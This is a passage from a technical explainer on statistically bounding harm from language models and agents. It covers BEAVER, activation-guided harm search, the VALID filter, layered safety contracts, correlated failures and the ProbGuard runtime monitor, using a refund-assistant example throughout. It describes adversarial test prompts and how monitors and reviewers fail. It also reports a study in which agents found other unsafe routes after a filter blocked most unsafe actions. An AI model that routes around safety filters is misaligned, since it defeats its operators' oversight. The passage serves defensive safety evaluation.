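Step 3 leaves both bounds unchanged, and step 4 can only bring them closer together, so the procedure can stop at any time and still give a sound result. To save memory, BEAVER follows at most the 500 most likely tokens at each point and leaves the probability of the others unresolved.

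Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one leaf per model call can reach a given tolerance in fewer calls. But the tolerance applies to each leaf separately, so a thousand leaves with a probability of 0.0005 each would all meet a tolerance of 0.001 and still leave half of the total probability unresolved.

Some harm tests can classify an answer as harmful before it is complete. If one forbidden word makes an answer harmful, for example, BEAVER can stop exploring the answer once that word appears, because no continuation can make it harmless. BEAVER cannot stop early on harmless answers, because an answer that begins harmlessly may still turn harmful. In the paper's toy example, a model writes shell commands, and a command is harmful if it deletes files, changes permissions or reads the password file. After eight model calls, BEAVER bounds the probability of harm between 0.09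 and 0.42. If it recognizes the forbidden commands at their first token, it saves three calls and the lower bound rises to 0.17, but the upper bound is still 0.42.

### Three labels and one model call

In version B of the refund assistant, where a fixed program asks the model for a label, the tree is tiny. Suppose that each of the three labels is a single token, that the program stops after one token, and that the shop's rules do not allow a refund for the message in question. The harm event is then the label "refund". Suppose also that the model gives "no refund" a probability of 0.930, "person" 0.050, "refund" 0.015 and all other tokens together 0.005. One model call reveals all these numbers:

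| Step | Lower bound on harm | Upper bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expand the root | 0 | 1 |
| Classify "no refund" as harmless | 0 | 0.070 |
| Classify "person" as harmless | 0 | 0.020 |
| Classify "refund" as harmful | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Classify all other tokens as harmless, because the program passes anything it does not recognize to an employee | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The result is exact. If the probability of "refund" had been 10⁻⁹, the same single call would have given it, whereas sampling would have needed about three billion draws. But the calculation covers only this message, and the shop still has to use sampling for next year's mail.

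The result also requires the harm test to be right about every label. Let f be the probability of the answers that the test wrongly classifies as harmful, and m the probability of those it wrongly classifies as harmless. Then

a − f ≤ P(harm) ≤ a + u + m

Unresolved answers add nothing to m, because the upper bound already treats all of them as harmful. If an employee misreads the return period and classifies the forbidden refund as permitted, m is 0.015, and the calculated probability of harm is 0 instead of 0.015. A second employee can easily check three decisions. For longer answers, BEAVER at least produces a list of classified answers with their probabilities, so reviewers can start with those that affect the bound most.

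### BEAVER's results

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with published weights, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the privacy task, the prompt lists five names and email addresses from the public archive of the energy company Enron, then a sixth name. An answer is harmful if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from that archive. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark marks as insecure, and pattern-matching rules are used to check the output for insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model completes a sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify scores the result. Answers have at most 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others. Each task has 300 prompts, and each prompt includes instructions designed to push the model towards harm.

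A prompt counts as risky if the lower bound on harm exceeds 10%, as safe if the upper bound is below 10%, and otherwise as open. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order:

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
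| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The models differ widely on toxicity but hardly at all on privacy. A "safe" prompt here may still produce a harmful answer almost one time in ten, about a million times the shop's target of 10⁻⁷.

The paper mainly compares BEAVER with a program that draws complete answers at random and adds the probability of each distinct answer to a harmful or harmless total. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as this program, with less than a quarter of the model calls. On code, it identified 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two programs gave nearly the same results, but the sampling program needed 13 times as many calls.

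The figure of 7.6 compares two ways of adding up exact probabilities. It does not show that BEAVER finds more risky prompts than ordinary statistical testing, which counts how often harm occurs across all sampled answers, including repeated ones. For Gemma-3-12B, the average probability of a toxic answer was at least 68%. The budget of 2,500 calls allows about 78 answers of 32 tokens. If 53 of those are toxic, the lower end of a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is above 50%, which would easily identify the prompt as risky. BEAVER's advantage is that its result for a prompt does not depend on which answers happen to be sampled.

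Wadhwa and colleagues do use a Clopper-Pearson interval to generalize from 300 prompts to the whole distribution they came from. The earlier figure of at least 42% risky prompts comes from the privacy task, where it holds for all five models. The paper's introduction applies it to all tasks, but the detailed results are lower for some. The guaranteed share is at least 27% for insecure code, and on toxicity it ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. The 10,000 prompts in the privacy distribution combine 50 requests with one invented role (an assistant that restores corrupted records) and randomly chosen sentences that add pressure. Other attacks could be more or less effective.

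All these numbers depend on the harm tests. The privacy test may count an address that the model copied from the five examples or guessed from their pattern, which would make the lower bound on real leaks too high. The toxicity results depend on the cut-off chosen for Detoxify's score. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, 243 were risky for Llama-3.1-8B at a cut-off of 0.4, and 201 at 0.8. We can't tell from either count how many toxic answers the classifier misses.

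BEAVER's bounds also assume that the system samples from the same probabilities used to compute the bounds. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with the same settings, 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts changed because the software serving the model did not return exactly the same probabilities each time. This variation hardly matters at a threshold of 10%, but anyone claiming a bound of 10⁻⁷ would have to show that it is too small to affect the result. A shop that uses a model through a supplier's interface usually cannot run BEAVER, because the method needs the full list of next-token probabilities.

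### Searching only for harmful answers

Nazeri and colleagues explore the same tree but look only for harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. Their search uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. For the prompt under test, they collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers from a model without safety restrictions. They then subtract one group's average activations from the other's, which gives a direction in the space of activations along which the two groups tend to separate.

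Each partial answer then gets a score:

score = (exploration bonus + similarity to the harmful direction, summed over the layers) × probability of the partial answer

The bonus helps the program explore beginnings that look harmless at first, and it shrinks as the answer gets longer. The program repeatedly expands the leaf with the highest score into its 10 or 20 most likely continuations. When the harm test flags a continuation, the program adds that continuation's probability to the lower bound and stops exploring it. This search uses half of the budget. The program uses the other half to extend the most promising leaves, adding the most likely token at each step, until they turn harmful or reach the length limit.

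The direction might be wrong, since nothing guarantees that harmfulness corresponds to a single direction in a given model. The lower bound is still sound, because the direction only determines where the program searches. Each number in the sum is the probability of a text that the harm test flagged, and the program counts no text twice, so the sum cannot exceed the true probability of harm. If the direction is useless, the program finds few such texts and the bound is near zero, which is correct but uninformative. An upper bound could not rely on a direction in the same way, because it also has to account for everything the search skipped.

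If the harm test misses harmful answers, this lower bound gets smaller and remains sound. False alarms, such as when the word list flags a refusal because it mentions Scapy, can raise the calculated bound above the true probability of harm.

Nazeri and colleagues allowed a thousand tokens per setting, enough for between a dozen and a hundred ordinary samples. Where sampling found no harmful answer, the search nearly always found some, but the resulting bounds were tiny, in one case 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰. One search found a stray token, "IAA", that led the model to harmful answers. The token had a low probability but was consistently among the ten most likely. A developer can use such examples to retrain the model, even if their probability is negligible.

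When harmful answers are common, the search does much worse than sampling. On a prompt that asks for ways to rob a bank, 8.6% of the answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.0 were harmful, and the Clopper-Pearson lower bound was 2.4%. The search gave a bound of only 4 × 10⁻⁹, because it adds up the probabilities of individual texts, and each harmful text may be extremely improbable even if a harmful answer is likely. The bound also depends on the search settings. For one prompt to the same model, raising the number of continuations from 10 to 20 raised the bound from 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. That setting also determines which tokens the model may draw, so part of the increase could reflect a real rise in the probability of harm.

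Wadhwa and colleagues, who object that a lower bound can never show safety, also compared the two methods. They reimplemented the search and gave it as many model calls as BEAVER had used on the same prompts. Of 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, the reimplemented search identified 20 as risky and BEAVER identified 47. Wadhwa and colleagues are a rival team, and the original search program might have done better than their version.

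### Why long answers stay unresolved

To bound harm from above, a program has to find harmless answers that together make up nearly all of the probability. This is hopeless for long answers. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens and the likeliest token at each step has probability 0.9, which would make for rather predictable text. The likeliest reply then has probability

0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

Every other reply is less likely, so a million classified replies cover at most 0.07% of the probability. Even if all of them are harmless, the upper bound on the probability of a harmful reply is still at least 99.93%.

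| Tokens in the answer | Probability of the likeliest answer | Fewest answers that could cover half of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 3 |
| 32 | 0.034 | 15 |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 19,000 |
| 200 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 710 million |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes every answer is as likely as the most likely one. If each of the 200 steps had one alternative token with the remaining probability of 0.1, it would take more than 10²⁶ answers to cover half of the total probability.

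BEAVER already searches in the best possible order for reaching a given tolerance, so a different order would not help. If the tolerance is 0.001 and each token on the most likely path has a probability of 0.9, even that path's probability falls below the tolerance after 66 tokens. BEAVER would then stop before completing any 200-token reply, and the upper bound on the probability of harm would still be 1.

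The effect already appears in the experiments of Wadhwa and colleagues, even though their answers are short. Across all five models, 6% of the verdicts were open in the privacy task, which had a limit of 16 tokens, and 46% were open in the code task, which had a limit of 32 tokens and a stricter tolerance. For Qwen3-4B on code, they lowered the tolerance in two steps from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. The average gap between the two bounds fell from 0.39 to 0.25 and then to 0.15, while the number of model calls per prompt rose from about 220 to 1,160 and then to 6,100. If this trend continued, a gap of 0.01 would take about 80 million calls per prompt.

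Harmless behaviour can be especially hard to confirm because it can be expressed in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning that some models write before they answer, then applied BEAVER to the answer that followed. In 301 cases, the reasoning of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request, but BEAVER could confirm only one of those answers as safe. A refusal can take so many forms that each has a probability below the tolerance, even if their combined probability is close to 1.

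Developers can reduce the unresolved probability by restricting how the model samples tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.7 and limited each sample to at most the 20 most likely tokens within the top 80% of the probability. The number of code prompts left open for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and the average gap shrank to 0.011, with about 300 model calls per prompt. These bounds hold only while the system uses those settings. A shop can enforce them in its own program, but the publisher of an open model cannot.

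When answers are short and come from a fixed list, the program can resolve almost all of the probability. It only needs to follow the paths that lead to an item on the list, so the number of model calls is at most the total number of tokens in the list. It can send everything else to an employee, as version B does. This is a reason to build systems around short answers where the task allows it.

The advantage partly disappears if the model reasons before it gives its label, because the label's probability depends on the reasoning, which may run to hundreds of tokens. For a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, 9 of 10 code prompts were risky after some samples of reasoning and safe after others. The shop can calculate the label's probability exactly for one sample of reasoning, but it has to average over many samples to bound the probability for the message.

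### Bounding off-topic answers for every prompt

BEAVER and the search by Nazeri and colleagues measure what a model does with one prompt, but customers choose the prompts when the system is in use. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) add a filter called VALID to the system and obtain bounds that hold for every possible prompt.

VALID needs two models. L is the capable model that writes the answers. G is a much smaller guide model, trained only on permitted text, such as medical answers for a health service's chatbot. G never sees the prompt. When L proposes an answer y of N tokens to a prompt x, the filter compares the probabilities that the two models assign to it, and accepts the answer if

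log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

The threshold k determines how much likelier an answer may be under L than under G, per token. If the filter rejects the answer, L proposes another. After T rejections, the system declines to answer. Write M(y | x) for the probability that the whole system returns y. Then, for every prompt x,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The system can return y only if the filter accepts it, which requires L(y | x) to be at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Each attempt therefore returns y with at most that probability, and since there are at most T attempts, the total probability is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). The prompt does not appear in this bound, so no wording of the prompt can raise it. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes a forbidden answer very likely under L, the filter rejects that answer.

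As an example, let k be 2, which allows a factor of 4 per token, let T be 1, and take answers of 20 tokens. A medical answer has a probability of 0.1 per token under L and 0.05 under G, a ratio of 2, so the filter accepts it. Advice on tax fraud has a probability of 0.1 per token under L but only 0.01 under G, a ratio of 10, so the filter rejects it. Other prompts might make L less likely to give this advice, and the filter might then accept it, but the system can never return it with a probability above (4 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

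Emde and colleagues tested the filter on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science and medical questions. When k was set so that the filter wrongly rejected 10% of the permitted answers, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic test answers in each case. For medical questions, L was Llama-3-8B and G had 184 million parameters. To bring the bound for every off-topic test answer to 10⁻⁵, the filter had to reject 15% of the permitted answers when L was allowed only one attempt.

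On a benchmark of medical research questions, L alone scored 73.4%. When the filter also had to accept the correct answer for a question to count, the score fell to 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. The developer also has to train G, and the system has to run G on every proposed answer and sometimes draw several answers from L. Running G takes comparatively little compute because G is so small.

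Each bound applies to only one answer. Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, for which they recommend a bound of about 10⁻⁹. If there are a thousand forbidden answers and each can have a probability of up to 10⁻⁹, the total can reach 10⁻⁶, or about 300 forbidden answers a year. The actual number of possible forbidden answers is vastly larger. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that summing the bounds over all of them is infeasible, and instead report the largest bound among a finite set of test answers.

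The probability that the system returns a forbidden answer of N tokens is at most 2^(kN) × T × G(F), where G(F) is the probability that the guide model produces a forbidden answer of that length. In the example with 20 tokens, the factor 2^(kN) is about 10¹². A bound of 10⁻⁷ would require G(F) to be below 10⁻¹⁹, which no test of the guide model could confirm. For answers of one token, the factor would be only 4.

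The formula for a single answer does not use a harm test, so an error in such a test cannot make the bound false. The developer still needs a definition of forbidden text to decide which answers need a low bound, and the largest bound on a test set may be too low for kinds of text that are missing from the set. The guide model also receives only the reply, without its context, so the filter may accept the same reply to very different questions. Emde and colleagues describe a chatbot for tax advice that might reply "Once a year" both to a question about tax reports and to one about how often to shower.

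The filter offers little protection against harmful answers on the permitted subject. Emde and colleagues note that a small guide model may be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A guide model trained on a shop's correspondence would give "Your order qualifies for a refund" a high probability whether or not the claim is true. In version B, the filter permits both labels, "refund" and "no refund", so it could not prevent the model from choosing the wrong one.

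## How risk adds up when a model acts over many steps

An agent may produce dozens or hundreds of outputs before it finishes a task, and a bound on one of them does not cover the rest. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The probability of at least one error in a task of 1,000 steps is then

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

A task of 20 steps would contain an error 2% of the time, and a task of 5,000 steps 99.3% of the time.

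Independence is a strong assumption, and safety claims can avoid it by using the union bound:

P(harm in at least one step) ≤ P(harm in step 1) + … + P(harm in step n)

The union bound, which adds up the probabilities of harm in each step, holds however the steps depend on each other, because the sum counts every task with a harm at least once. To keep the probability of harm in a 1,000-step task below 10⁻⁶, it is enough to keep it below 10⁻⁹ in each step. Assuming independence would hardly relax this requirement, since the formula for independent steps gives almost the same result when the probabilities are this small. The two results differ when harm is more common. At 0.001 per step, the union bound for 1,000 steps is 1, which rules out no probability. The true probability could be as low as 0.1%, if all the harms fall in the same few tasks, or as high as 100%, if every task contains exactly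 one.

Testing steps instead of tasks doesn't reduce the amount of testing. By the zero-failure rule, a bound of 10⁻⁹ per step requires three billion steps without a failure. That equals three million tasks of 1,000 steps, which is also what a direct bound of 10⁻⁶ per task requires. This count is too low, because steps from the same task are not independent trials. Version A of the refund assistant can make up to twenty tool calls per message, so a target of 10⁻⁷ per message allows a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per call.

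### Why an agent's steps are not repeated trials

An agent's output becomes part of its later input. If version A looks up the wrong customer's order in its second step, the payment goes to the wrong person even if every later step is correct for that order. The mistake also puts the agent in a situation that tests of ordinary steps may barely have covered. Its error rate there could be much higher than usual, or lower if it notices a contradiction and starts again.

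Probability theory has an exact formula for this case:

P(no error in n steps) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − e_n)

Here e₂ is the probability of an error in step 2 given that step 1 contained none, and so on. These values are hard to find. A tester cannot measure e₁₀ by giving the agent a collection of typical tenth steps, because the agent's own first nine steps determine which tenth steps occur.

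The formula also requires a definition of "error" under which a task without errors causes no harm. There may be no such definition if each step is judged on its own. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove to boil water and then goes to fetch a package from the porch. Each action is safe on its own, but together they leave the stove on unattended. In the shop, version A might change the card in a customer's record when a message asks for it, and later refund an order to the card on record. The shop's rules may allow both steps, and a harm test that examines one step at a time would then find nothing wrong, even if the message came from an impostor and the refund went to a stranger.

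Dantas and colleagues call such effects "individually plausible yet collectively catastrophic". They found that the guarantees of runtime monitors, which watch an agent while it works, cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents then found other unsafe routes. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. The remaining tasks did not necessarily end in harm, because a task had to be both safe and correct to count. Dantas and colleagues want to see this single study replicated.

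### Contracts between layers

Bensalem and colleagues divide an agent's safety into layers instead of steps. Each layer has a probabilistic contract, which consists of an assumption about what the layer receives, a guarantee about what it does, and the probability that the guarantee holds. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms in a care home, check whether the residents have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and avoid disturbing anyone who is resting. A language model turns the request into a plan.

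The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intention, the rules of the home and ethical limits before the robot observes anything. It assumes the request comes from an authorized person, and it guarantees the plan includes only permitted rooms and breaks no rule. The operational layer then uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act under present conditions. For example, it blocks a visit to a room that is closed for a clinical procedure. The functional layer supervises the robot's movements, stops it when a resident steps into its path and limits the force of its arm. Each later layer assumes what the layer before it guarantees.

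The system is safe if all three guarantees hold. Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities of the user, operational and functional guarantees, and let F_U, F_O and F_F be the events that they fail. Bensalem and colleagues give four formulas:

- B1: P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2
- B2: P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 + P(F_U and F_O) + P(F_U and F_F) + P(F_O and F_F)
- B3: P(safe) = 1 − P(F_U or F_O or F_F)
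- B4: P(safe) = p_U × p_(O|U) × p_(F|OU)

In B4, p_(O|U) is the probability that the operational guarantee holds given that the user guarantee holds. p_(F|OU) is the probability that the functional guarantee holds given that the user and operational guarantees both hold.

Suppose that the three guarantees hold with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. Their failure probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3% add up to 6%, so by the union bound all three hold with probability at least 0.94. The system fails at least as often as its worst layer, so its true failure probability is between 3% and 6%.

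The other formulas need to know how often layers fail together. Suppose that each pair of layers fails together in 0.4% of tasks, and that these include 0.3% in which all three fail:

| Formula | Result | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.940 | The three separate probabilities |
| Product, assuming independence | 0.941 | The three separate probabilities |
| B2 | 0.952 | Also the joint failures of each pair |
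| B3 | 0.949 | Also the joint failures of all three |
| B4 | 0.99 × 0.984 × 0.974 = 0.949 | The conditional probabilities |

B2 is not a lower bound because it exceeds the exact value. It adds the three pairwise probabilities but doesn't then subtract the probability that all three layers fail together. If all three layers failed in the same 2% of tasks and nowhere else, B2 would put the probability of safety at 100%, while the true value would be 98%. A correct version adds only the two largest pairwise probabilities to B1. This gives a lower bound because the pairwise probability it leaves out is at least as large as the probability that all three layers fail together. In the earlier example, it gives 0.948.

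The error also appears in Bensalem and colleagues' calculations for the robot, where B2 is 0.830, above the exact B3 of 0.826. Their B4 is 0.857, although B3 and B4 are exact expressions for the same probability. They differ because the conditional probabilities chosen for B4 imply that the user and operational layers fail together in 4.3% of tasks, while B3 uses 2%. All these inputs are illustrative, so no measured result depends on them, but a developer who used B2 as a certificate would overstate the system's safety.

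Bensalem and colleagues say that none of the probabilities in their formulas, including the conditional ones, can be calculated analytically for agents built on language models. Developers have to estimate them from recorded runs, whose steps are not independent. Several statistical methods tolerate some dependence, but Bensalem and colleagues say nobody has yet extended these methods to runs of varying length with several layers. Estimation errors also add up, so if each of the three probabilities in B1 could be one percentage point too high, the result could be three points too high.

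The problem is smaller for whole tasks. If a developer draws tasks independently and leaves the system unchanged, p_(O|U) is the share of tasks in which the operational guarantee held, out of those in which the user guarantee held, and the Clopper-Pearson interval applies. But a developer who can run whole tasks and judge their outcomes can also measure P(safe) directly, without any of the four formulas. Dividing the system into layers saves testing only if some of the evidence comes from elsewhere, such as a proof about the code that limits the robot's speed.

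### Are three layers necessary?

Bensalem and colleagues also claim that a safe design needs at least three separately certified stages. They start from three requirements. A system must check its plan against intentions and rules before it acts, using only what it knows before observing the world. It can check the conditions around it only after observing them, and its movements only while it is moving. They argue that a design with fewer stages either violates one of these requirements or has three stages hidden inside one component.

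The final clause makes the claim almost impossible to refute. If someone presents one program that runs all the checks in turn, Bensalem and colleagues would count it as three stages with hidden boundaries. They want the boundaries visible because an outsider cannot measure the reliability of a stage buried in a larger program. But the argument shows only that a check has to wait for the facts it uses. There are three stages because they chose to sort safety into three kinds.

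The refund assistant fits this scheme poorly. Whether the shop's rules allow a refund depends on the date and price of the order, so the check against the rules cannot be completed until the system has read the records. Bensalem and colleagues justify the early check on the grounds that physical actions are often irreversible, but reading a record changes nothing. In version B, the program can compare the rule, the record and the amount at a single point just before the payment, and there is no movement to supervise afterwards. The proof assumes that harm can still occur during execution when the conditions are acceptable, which excludes such systems. It is therefore more convincing for robots than for agents that work with databases and payments.

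### When parts fail together

Layers that use the same language model are likely to fail on the same inputs. Such correlated failures can make a safety calculation too cautious or too optimistic, depending on how many of the parts have to work.

If every part must work, assuming that parts fail independently is usually cautious. Suppose two parts each fail in 1% of tasks. Under independence, both work in 98.01% of tasks. If they always fail in the same tasks, both work in 99%. The system is less reliable than the independence calculation suggests only if the parts tend to fail in different tasks, for instance if one fails on long messages and the other on short ones. Even if they never fail together, both work in 98% of tasks, just 0.01 percentage points below the figure for independence. Bensalem and colleagues, whose three layers must all work, conclude that correlation makes their bounds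 too pessimistic but not wrong.

Assuming that failures are independent is dangerous when only one of several barriers has to work. Suppose that two filters each miss 1% of wrongful payments. The share that gets past both can be anywhere from 0 to 1%, depending on how many of the same payments they miss. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.01%, which may be too low by a factor of 100. With a third filter of the same quality, multiplication gives 0.0001%, but the true rate may still be 1%.

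*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail together. The researchers ran 18,000 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, in which one agent handed its work to another. Ordinary code scored each agent, because a model acting as judge could have added correlation of its own. In a third of the tasks, both agents used the same model, Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters. In those tasks, when at least one agent failed, both failed 90.0% of the time. Replacing the second agent's model with a different one from the same company significantly reduced the association. Using a model from another company instead did not reduce it significantly further, although the researchers had predicted it would.

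The correlation coefficients in the experiments ranged from 0.58 to 0.92. If these values applied to the two filters that each miss 1% of wrongful payments, both filters would miss the same payment in 0.6% to 0.9% of cases, roughly 60 to 90 times the rate if they failed independently. This extrapolation is uncertain because the agents in the experiments failed often, with a success rate of about 61% when they used the same model, and we can't tell from these data whether rare failures overlap more or less than common ones. Hard tasks probably account for part of the overlap, and in a handoff the second agent may also inherit a mistake from the first.

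A second model that reviews payments reduces the shop's risk only if it catches the first model's mistakes. Suppose that version A proposes a wrongful payment for one message in 1,000, and that a reviewing model misses 1% of the wrongful payments in a test set. If the reviewer also missed 1% of version A's wrongful payments, the shop would make an average of one harmful payment in 100,000 messages. But if employees invented the wrongful payments in the test set, the test result is weak evidence of how often the reviewer would miss the ones that version A proposes. A message that persuades the agent may also persuade the reviewer, and in the worst case the reviewer prevents no wrongful payments. The shop has to measure the reviewer's miss rate on version A's own errors, and it needs many of them if the rate is low. Correlated failures also limit the gain from taking a vote among several answers,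 which a later section covers.

### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Bhardwaj introduced the framework behind this experiment in an earlier paper from 2026. A contract contains hard rules, which the agent must never break, and soft rules, which it may break briefly. An agent satisfies the contract with parameters p, δ and k if two conditions each hold with probability at least p over a whole session. The first is that the agent obeys every hard rule at every step. The second is that whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below 1 − δ, that share recovers within k steps. Here δ is the tolerated deviation, although Bensalem and colleagues describe it as setting the confidence level. Because p applies to a session of a given length, it already includes the accumulation of error over the steps, and a longer session needs a new value of p.

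For two agents in a chain, the earlier paper multiplies each agent's probability of success and the probability that the handoff works. If all three are 0.99, the result is 0.970. This assumes that the second agent's success doesn't depend on what happened in the first, and Bhardwaj and colleagues present their experiment as evidence against that assumption. But because every agent in a chain must succeed, positive correlation only makes the product an underestimate, so it is still a valid lower bound. The objection does matter for reviewers and other backups, which help less when they tend to fail together with the agent they back up.

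Another calculation needs no assumption about how failures are related. A developer counts how often single stages, pairs of stages and triples of stages succeed on the same tasks. A computer then searches all the joint distributions that agree with these counts, allowing for sampling error, and reports the lowest probability that every stage succeeds. For a system with four stages and 717 tasks, the counts for single stages and pairs gave a lower bound of 0.2455, and adding triples raised it to 0.4116. Counts for single stages alone would often give no useful bound. For example, if each of four stages succeeds 75% of the time, the probability that all succeed could be as low as zero.

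Fitting a standard statistical model to the correlations gives higher numbers, but they can be too high. In one constructed example, three stages each succeed 60% of the time, and any two succeed together 46.5% of the time. A common model puts the chance that all three succeed together at 39.2%, but the true value is 33.0%. More data narrows the confidence interval around 39.2% until it excludes the true value. When a developer has run the whole chain, Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend counting complete successes directly.

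Another of their methods allows a team to check the results after every task and stop whenever it likes. The team starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each task by

1 + λ(y − p₀)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, p₀ is the success rate to beat, and λ is a stake between 0 and 1/p₀. For 95% confidence, the score has to reach 20. The method does not assume that tasks are independent. With a stake close to the maximum, a run without failures reaches 20 after about 3/ε tasks, where ε = 1 − p₀, just as in the zero-failure rule, but a single failure reduces the score almost to zero. The conclusion is also weaker than it looks. A score of 20 is evidence against the hypothesis that the chance of success, given the earlier results, was at or below p₀ in every task. It does not follow that the chance is above p₀ in the next one.

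### Predicting harm from recorded runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use recorded runs to estimate, in the middle of a task, how likely the agent is to cause harm later on. ProbGuard, their monitoring program, works as follows:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. In the stove example, they are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. The answers together define a state, so three questions allow at most eight states.
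2. The program records runs of the agent, translates each run into a sequence of states and counts the transitions between them.
3. It converts the counts into probabilities. If the agent was in state i on n_i occasions and moved from there to state j on n_ij of them, the estimated probability of this transition is (n_ij + 1)/(n_i + k_i). Here k_i is the number of transitions from i that the expert considers possible. Adding 1 keeps a possible transition from getting a probability of zero merely because no run contained it.
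4. While the agent works, the program calculates the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state from its current one. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the program stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The result of the third step is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Suppose that version A has not yet checked an order. In its next step it checks the order with probability 0.85, stays in the same state with probability 0.10 and pays without checking with probability 0.05. If payments after a check are always safe, the probability h of eventually paying without a check satisfies

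h = 0.05 + 0.10 × h

which gives h ≈ 0.056. The probability of remaining safe is 94.4%, so a monitor with a threshold of 95% would intervene.

Given enough runs, ProbGuard guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that the probability of safety in the learned chain differs from that in the true chain by at most ε. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate the number of runs required for ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence. The household robot needs between 530 and 100,000, depending on the task. The self-driving car needs between 185 and 1,016, using a weaker guarantee and plain frequencies without the added 1. Their experiments used only 30 runs per task or traffic scenario, so the guarantee does not apply to their results. They state that they chose this small number to test whether the warnings are useful.

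The minimum of 185 runs comes from Hoeffding's inequality with ε = 0.1, so meeting it still leaves a tolerance of ten percentage points. The shop's target of 10⁻⁷ would require impractically many runs, and using the chain does not reduce that number. Without the 1 added to each transition count, and if every recorded run continues to its end, the chain's probability of harm from the start of a task equals the share of recorded runs that ended in harm, because the counted transitions into and out of each intermediate state balance. With the added 1, the probability of a rare harm mostly reflects the addition. For example, if a state with three possible transitions occurs 30 times, a transition that never happened gets a probability of 1/33, or 3%. The chain is useful for comparing situations within a task, which a count of final outcomes cannot do.

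Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
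| Add a warning to the prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most of the unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. The warning reduced unsafe runs by 65% and preserved four fifths of the completed tasks. These are worthwhile improvements for an agent that was unsafe in two runs out of five, but an unsafe rate of 2.6% is still far too high for an agent that makes payments or operates a stove.

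The driving tests used Apollo, a system of neural networks and handwritten code that contains no language model. In each of seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, the monitor raised an alarm beforehand. With the alarm threshold θ set to 0.3, it raised no alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also report a warning 38.66 seconds before a collision, but at the threshold used there, θ = 0.7, the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so its alarms gave no information about danger.

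The states are another source of error, because a single state can combine situations with different risks. Suppose the shop's monitor has a state "order checked". In 99% of cases the agent has checked the customer's own order, and the probability of a wrongful payment is 0.1%. In the other 1% it has checked someone else's order, and the probability is 50%. The chain represents both cases as one state with the average probability, about 0.6%. In the dangerous cases, the monitor therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 80 and will probably let the agent continue. The average is also wrong if an impostor deliberately brings about the dangerous case, because the 1% frequency no longer applies.

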